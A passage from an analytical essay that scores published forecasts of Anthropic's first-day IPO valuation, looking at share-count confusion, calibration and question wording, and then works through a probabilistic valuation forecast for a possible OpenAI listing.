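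The change from the private round price to the offer price is the hardest part to forecast, because it depends on both revenue growth and how much investors pay per dollar of revenue. The forecasting company FutureSearch puts Anthropic's run-rate revenue at $81 billion in October, 72% above the $47 billion of late May. The share price rose only 43% between the private round and the offer, so investors paid about 17% less per dollar of run-rate revenue in November than in May.

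### How the range narrows before a listing

When quantities multiply, a convenient measure of uncertainty is the standard deviation of the logarithm, σ. An 80% interval then runs from the median divided by e^(1.28σ) to the median multiplied by e^(1.28σ). If the uncertainties are independent, the combined σ is the square root of the sum of the squared σs.

The table applies this to Anthropic at five dates, using only simple rules. Before the offer price is known, D is 1.12, which is between the medians suggested earlier for companies that price within their range and for those that price above it. Once the offer price is known to be above the range, D is 1.20. The October forecast assumes that the share price has grown in line with revenue since May, and the November 10 forecast starts from the middle of the price range.

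| Latest information | σ | Forecast of first close | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding round, May 28 | 0.45 | $67 | $38–119 |
| Prospectus, October 26 | 0.29 | $93 | $64–135 |
| Price range, November 10 | 0.21 | $83 | $63–108 |
| Offer price, November 18 | 0.16 | $100 | $81–122 |
| Opening price, November 19 | 0.10 | $113 | $99–128 |
| **First close** | | **$97.17** | |

The values of σ are partly judgment. The May value assumes annual volatility of 60%, and the November 18 value comes from the spread of first-day returns estimated earlier. The last value is consistent with the case histories, since 13 of the 16 earlier listings in the two tables moved by 12% or less between the open and the close. The early intervals should be slightly wider because the steps are not fully independent: companies that price above their range tend to jump more.

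The forecast did not improve at every stage. The cautious price range lowered it, and the opening price raised it so far that the first close fell just outside the interval. More information improves a forecast on average, but a particular piece can make it worse.

This test is also lenient, because the person who wrote the rules already knew the outcome, and because the May price of $58 a share relies on a share count that Anthropic published only in November.

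### Scoring the forecasts of Anthropic's first close

The most detailed public record of such forecasts is FutureSearch's *Anthropic and OpenAI IPO Dates and Valuations* (2026). On October 26, two weeks before Anthropic published a price range, FutureSearch's median forecast for Anthropic's value at the close of its first trading day was $1.81 trillion, with an 80% interval of $1.26 trillion to $2.52 trillion. FutureSearch assumed that Anthropic would sell its shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $1.6 trillion and that they would then gain 10% to 20%. Anthropic sold them at a fully diluted valuation of $1.49 trillion, and they gained 17%.

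But after the listing, FutureSearch graded the forecast on issued shares. By that count, the company was worth $1.28 trillion at the first close, so the forecast was about 40% too high and the outcome was barely inside the forecast interval. (Earlier tables give $1.30 trillion because they include the greenshoe shares.) By the fully diluted count, the forecast was only 3% too high.

The error came from mixing the basic and fully diluted share counts. Investors who talked of $1.5 trillion meant the fully diluted value, and FutureSearch built its forecast on that number. It had noted in October that either count might apply, but thought the choice could change the result by only 5% to 10%. The diluted value turned out to be more than a third higher than the basic one.

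By November 24 the basic value had dropped to $1.09 trillion, below the interval. On December 3 the basic value was $1.62 trillion and the diluted value was $2.18 trillion. The October forecast was therefore between 66% too high and 17% too low, depending on the day and the share count. Only the first close counts for scoring, because that is what FutureSearch set out to forecast.

FutureSearch's earlier forecasts missed for a different reason: they greatly underestimated Anthropic's revenue growth. At the end of March, *How to Forecast IPO Dates and Valuations* (2026) gave a median valuation of $560 billion. *Anthropic IPO Valuation Forecast After the $30B Run Rate Announcement* (2026) raised this to $643 billion on April 8, with a 90th percentile of $1.04 trillion. The new median was about 21 times Anthropic's run-rate revenue at the time. The same multiple of its annualized third-quarter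 revenue would have given almost $1.5 trillion, so the multiple was reasonable.

Polymarket traders made the same mistake about share counts. In early November, the market *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* showed a 65.5% chance of a first close between $1.5 trillion and $1.75 trillion and only 6.5% for $1.25 trillion to $1.5 trillion. Duprey (2026), in *Anthropic's $1.5 Trillion IPO Odds Just Collapsed to 28%*, explains that Polymarket counts issued shares, and on that count the offer price valued the company at only about $1.1 trillion. The chance of the lower bracket rose to 40% the day before the listing and 62% on the day, and the first close fell in that bracket. Much of this shift probably reflected traders learning which shares Polymarket counted.

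A valuation contract on the trading venue MNX stood at $1.739 trillion on November 18, according to Manifold's *Anthropic IPO Market Cap (MNX)*. That was within 1% of the diluted value at the next day's close.

Scholars and analysts also published estimates of what Anthropic was worth, as distinct from where its shares would trade. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, makes this distinction in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* (2026), where he expected investors to price the company on popular measures such as run-rate revenue rather than estimate its worth. He valued the company at $1.48 trillion, according to 金融界's *幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026), assuming revenue of about $1 trillion in 2036. His best case for revenue that year was $1.5 trillion and his worst was $200 billion.

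At the other extreme, the research firm New Constructs thought Anthropic might be worth $144 billion. It argued that a $2 trillion valuation would require profits twice Nvidia's by 2035 (Dina, 2026, *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’*).

| Forecast or estimate | Date in 2026 | Value | Compared with diluted first close ($1.75 trillion) | Compared with basic first close ($1.30 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
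| FutureSearch | April 8 | $0.64 trillion | −63% | −51% |
| FutureSearch | June 10 | $1.10 trillion | −37% | −15% |
| New Constructs | October 16 | $0.14 trillion | −92% | −89% |
| FutureSearch | October 26 | $1.81 trillion | +3% | +39% |
| Damodaran | October 28 | $1.48 trillion | −15% | +14% |
| Polymarket, median | early November | $1.66 trillion | −5% | +28% |
| MNX | November 18 | $1.74 trillion | −1% | +34% |

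FutureSearch's June forecast looks better than its October one when measured on the basic share count, although FutureSearch understood the company much better by October. The June growth forecast was too low, which happened to offset the confusion over shares.

Damodaran's figure was within 1% of the diluted value at the offer price, but it could easily have been different, since his best case for 2036 revenue is more than seven times his worst. The finance scholar Ludovic Phalippou thinks such models are of little use for a company like this. In *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?* (2026), he argues that the inputs matter far more than the mathematics, and jokes that the gap between $1 trillion and $1.5 trillion probably comes from assuming permanent growth of 3% or 3.5%. That change would matter less than he suggests, because at a 9% discount rate it raises the value of the distant profits by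 only about 9%. But Damodaran's wide revenue range supports his main point.

### Why one good forecast proves little

A forecaster is well calibrated if 80% of outcomes fall inside their 80% intervals. One outcome inside the interval is weak evidence of this. Suppose a forecaster is equally likely to be well calibrated or so overconfident that only half of outcomes fall inside. One outcome inside the interval raises the chance that they are well calibrated from 50% to 62%. Nine inside in ten independent forecasts would raise it to 96%.

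Forecasts of the same listing are not independent. Of FutureSearch's four intervals, from March, April, June and October, two contained the basic value at the first close and one contained the diluted value. The March and April misses had the same cause, so they are close to a single failure. Nearly all the late forecasts in the table drew on the same reports of a $1.5 trillion offering, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

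Success rates can also reward vagueness. An interval from $100 billion to $10 trillion would have contained Anthropic's value on either count, but it would have been too wide to be useful. A fair score therefore has to reward intervals for being narrow as well as correct. The Brier score does something similar for yes-or-no questions. It squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better. On October 26, FutureSearch gave a 57% chance of an Anthropic listing by the end of November, and Polymarket gave 88%. Anthropic listed on November 19, so FutureSearch scored 0.18 and Polymarket scored 0.01.

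Readers also tend to remember the forecasts that came true. FutureSearch lists its misses on the same page as its successes, which makes its record much more useful than a single accurate forecast from someone whose other forecasts can no longer be found.

### Wording a forecast question

Anthropic's listing shows how much depends on the wording of a question. It has to settle at least these points:

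- **Which shares count.** A question about issued shares should say whether they include greenshoe shares and other classes of stock. Anthropic sold 313 million non-voting Class N shares alongside its offering, worth $30 billion at the first close.
- **Which price counts.** The offer price, the opening price and the official first close differed by up to 34% for Anthropic. "The IPO valuation" could refer to any of them.
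- **What counts as a listing.** The question should name the eligible exchanges and say whether a direct listing or a merger with a listed company qualifies.
- **What happens without a listing.** Polymarket had a separate outcome for no IPO by the end of 2027. The MNX contract falls back on the last public valuation if there is no listing before 2028. FutureSearch's first question about dates allowed the answer "never" after three years. Each rule calls for a different forecast even if everyone agrees about the company.
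- **Which source decides.** Brackets need this most. Anthropic's diluted value at the first close was almost exactly $1.75 trillion, the border between two of Polymarket's brackets, so a tiny difference in the share count would have changed the winner if the market had used diluted shares.

A forecasting question about OpenAI could define the company's value as the official closing price on its first day of trading on Nasdaq or the NYSE, multiplied by all shares outstanding after the offering according to the final prospectus, excluding the underwriters' option to buy extra shares (the greenshoe). It could also include a rule that voids the question if OpenAI has not listed by the end of 2028.

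### OpenAI's plans and latest valuation

OpenAI announced on June 8, 2026, that it had confidentially filed for an IPO. The Business Times' *OpenAI files for US IPO after rival Anthropic* (2026) mentioned a target valuation of up to $1 trillion and a possible listing in September. But OpenAI warned that "it may be a while" because some of its plans were easier to carry out as a private company, according to Morningstar's *OpenAI joins the mega-AI lab IPO race, but timing is uncertain*.

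Three weeks later, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that chief executive Sam Altman was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. In September, Altman ruled out a 2026 listing. In early November, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company expected to be ready in 2027, according to *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026). OpenAI had still not published a registration statement by late November.

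Private investors have meanwhile valued OpenAI at more than the $1 trillion Altman wanted. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March at a valuation of $852 billion. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that it raised a first $11 billion in November at $1.25 trillion. The total had reached $15 billion by November 12, according to *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (24/7 Wall St., 2026). *消息称 OpenAI 完成 110 亿美元首期新融资，估值 1.25 万亿美元* (杨, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that OpenAI first sought at least $30 billion at $1.4 trillion and scaled back after listed AI shares fell sharply.

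The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months. OpenAI's latest funding round therefore valued the company at 25 times revenue. FutureSearch estimates that OpenAI will lose $65 billion in 2026 under standard accounting rules. The widely quoted loss of $14 billion leaves out some costs.

### What Anthropic's price implies for OpenAI

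Many commentators expect investors to judge OpenAI by comparison with Anthropic. An investor quoted by Fortune (2026) says that whichever company files first sets the benchmark for those that follow. PitchBook expects investors to price OpenAI's offering against Anthropic's gross margin, the part of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. On this view, a rise in Anthropic's share price is good for OpenAI because it shows that investors expect strong demand for AI generally. The best evidence for this view is the cut in OpenAI's funding round, since a fall in the prices of listed AI companies apparently lowered what private investors would pay for OpenAI.

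Anthropic's share price is an unstable basis for valuing OpenAI, however. At the offer price, Anthropic was worth about 18 times its October run-rate revenue, a multiple that would value OpenAI at $0.9 trillion. By December 3 the multiple was 27, which would value OpenAI at $1.35 trillion, although OpenAI's revenue had hardly changed. The two companies' revenue figures are also hard to compare, because Anthropic counts its partners' share of sales as revenue.

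Others think the two companies compete for the same investors' money. Tech Brew's *Anthropic’s opening bid* notes that similar companies often list close together and that the later ones tend to do worse. Patrick Corrigan, a law professor at Notre Dame quoted in O'Brien's (2026) *Top analyst sees ‘opening of the floodgates for the IPO market’*, also saw an advantage in going first. If Anthropic's share price is high partly because it is the only large, specialized AI developer whose shares US investors can buy, OpenAI's listing would end that scarcity and could lower both companies' prices. Altman disagrees, and told Semafor that demand for AI shares far exceeds supply, as Stan reports. He has an interest in saying so, but investors did order several times as many shares as SpaceX and Anthropic offered. A year between the listings would also give investors time to find more money.

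Bad news for one company can also be good news for the other. Damodaran attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to OpenAI's gains in market share. Brockman says that most of OpenAI's revenue now comes from business customers, which are Anthropic's main market, so this rivalry is probably growing. Lyft's fall lowered Uber's price in 2019 because investors changed their minds about ride-hailing as a whole. But if Anthropic's shares fell because its customers were moving to OpenAI, OpenAI's value should rise.

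Forecasters can partly separate these explanations by comparing Anthropic's share price with other prices. If other AI shares and OpenAI's secondary price rise too, investors are probably becoming more optimistic about AI in general, whereas a rise in Anthropic's shares alone probably reflects news about the company. Forecasters can also watch SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, whose shares fell in June on the report that OpenAI might delay its listing. The clearest evidence of competition for money would be a fall in Anthropic's shares when OpenAI announces the size of its offering, without any bad news about AI.

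### A worked forecast for OpenAI

The forecast assumes that OpenAI lists about a year after its November 2026 round, close to FutureSearch's median date of November 16, 2027. It starts from V₀ = $1.25 trillion.

| Factor | Median | 80% range | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, market until the listing | 1.06 | 0.85–1.32 | 0.17 |
| S, OpenAI's own step to the offer price | 1.00 | 0.48–2.09 | 0.575 |
| D, first-day move | 1.12 | 0.91–1.37 | 0.16 |
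| From first close to six months later | 0.90 | 0.53–1.54 | 0.42 |

The median for M is based on an ordinary year for US shares. D is the same as in the Anthropic test, because nobody knows yet whether OpenAI would price its shares above its range. Together, the σ values for M and S correspond to annual volatility of 60%.

S is only 1.00 even though OpenAI's revenue will probably grow, because the investors who paid $1.25 trillion already expected growth. If they paid a fair price and expected to earn 12% a year, the average value after a year is 12% above that price, but the median is about 6% below it, since a few very large gains pull up the average. The table's medians for M and S imply a 6% rise instead, because companies tend to list after good news and a listing removes the discount for shares that are hard to resell.

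If OpenAI raises $75 billion in its offering, its median value at the first close is

(1.25 × 1.06 × 1.00 + 0.075) × 1.12 = $1.57 trillion

The three σ values combine to 0.62, and e^(1.28 × 0.62) is about 2.2, so the 80% interval is about $0.7 trillion to $3.5 trillion. The first close has a little more than a one-in-three chance of being below $1.25 trillion.

The median forecast for six months later is $1.4 trillion, which is 10% lower, with an interval of $0.5 trillion to $3.7 trillion. A share with volatility of 60% and an average return of zero has a median return of about −9% over half a year, so the 10% reduction assumes no special weakness after the IPO. Applying the median six-month loss of 21% from the case histories would give $1.2 trillion instead.

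All of these are fully diluted values. Issued shares were about 74% of the diluted count at Anthropic and 96% at SpaceX, counting only staff options and awards as dilution. OpenAI's first close of $1.57 trillion could therefore be worth $1.2 trillion to $1.5 trillion on issued shares. FutureSearch's median of $1.55 trillion uses issued shares, so it is more optimistic than it first appears. Its 80% interval, $0.67 trillion to $4.25 trillion, is wider still. Its median has also moved, from $1.13 trillion in late August to $1.70 trillion in mid-October and $1.42 trillion in mid-November.

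The disagreement over Anthropic's price matters less than this uncertainty. When OpenAI raised money in early November, derivative traders expected Anthropic's shares to trade at about $94, and on December 3 they closed near $121. The median forecast for OpenAI's value at its first close stays at $1.57 trillion if this rise is news about Anthropic alone. Someone who sees it mainly as news about AI demand might apply half of the percentage rise to OpenAI, which would lift the median to about $1.8 trillion. The cut in OpenAI's funding round suggests that some of the rise should carry over, but Anthropic's shares have swung too widely to show how much.

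These figures all assume that OpenAI lists. FutureSearch's dates imply a slightly better than even chance that it will list by the end of 2027, and a 10% chance that it still won't have listed by April 2029. OpenAI's executives sound more confident about 2027, but the possible date has slipped by at least several months since June. A reasonable estimate of the chance that OpenAI lists by the end of 2027 is 55%.

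The 45% chance that OpenAI is still private at the end of 2027 affects any forecast of its value on that date, because companies postpone offerings mainly when investors will not pay the price the companies want. If OpenAI's median value in that case would be $1.0 trillion, with about as much uncertainty as if it had listed, combining the two cases gives a median of about $1.3 trillion and an 80% interval of $0.6 trillion to $3.0 trillion.
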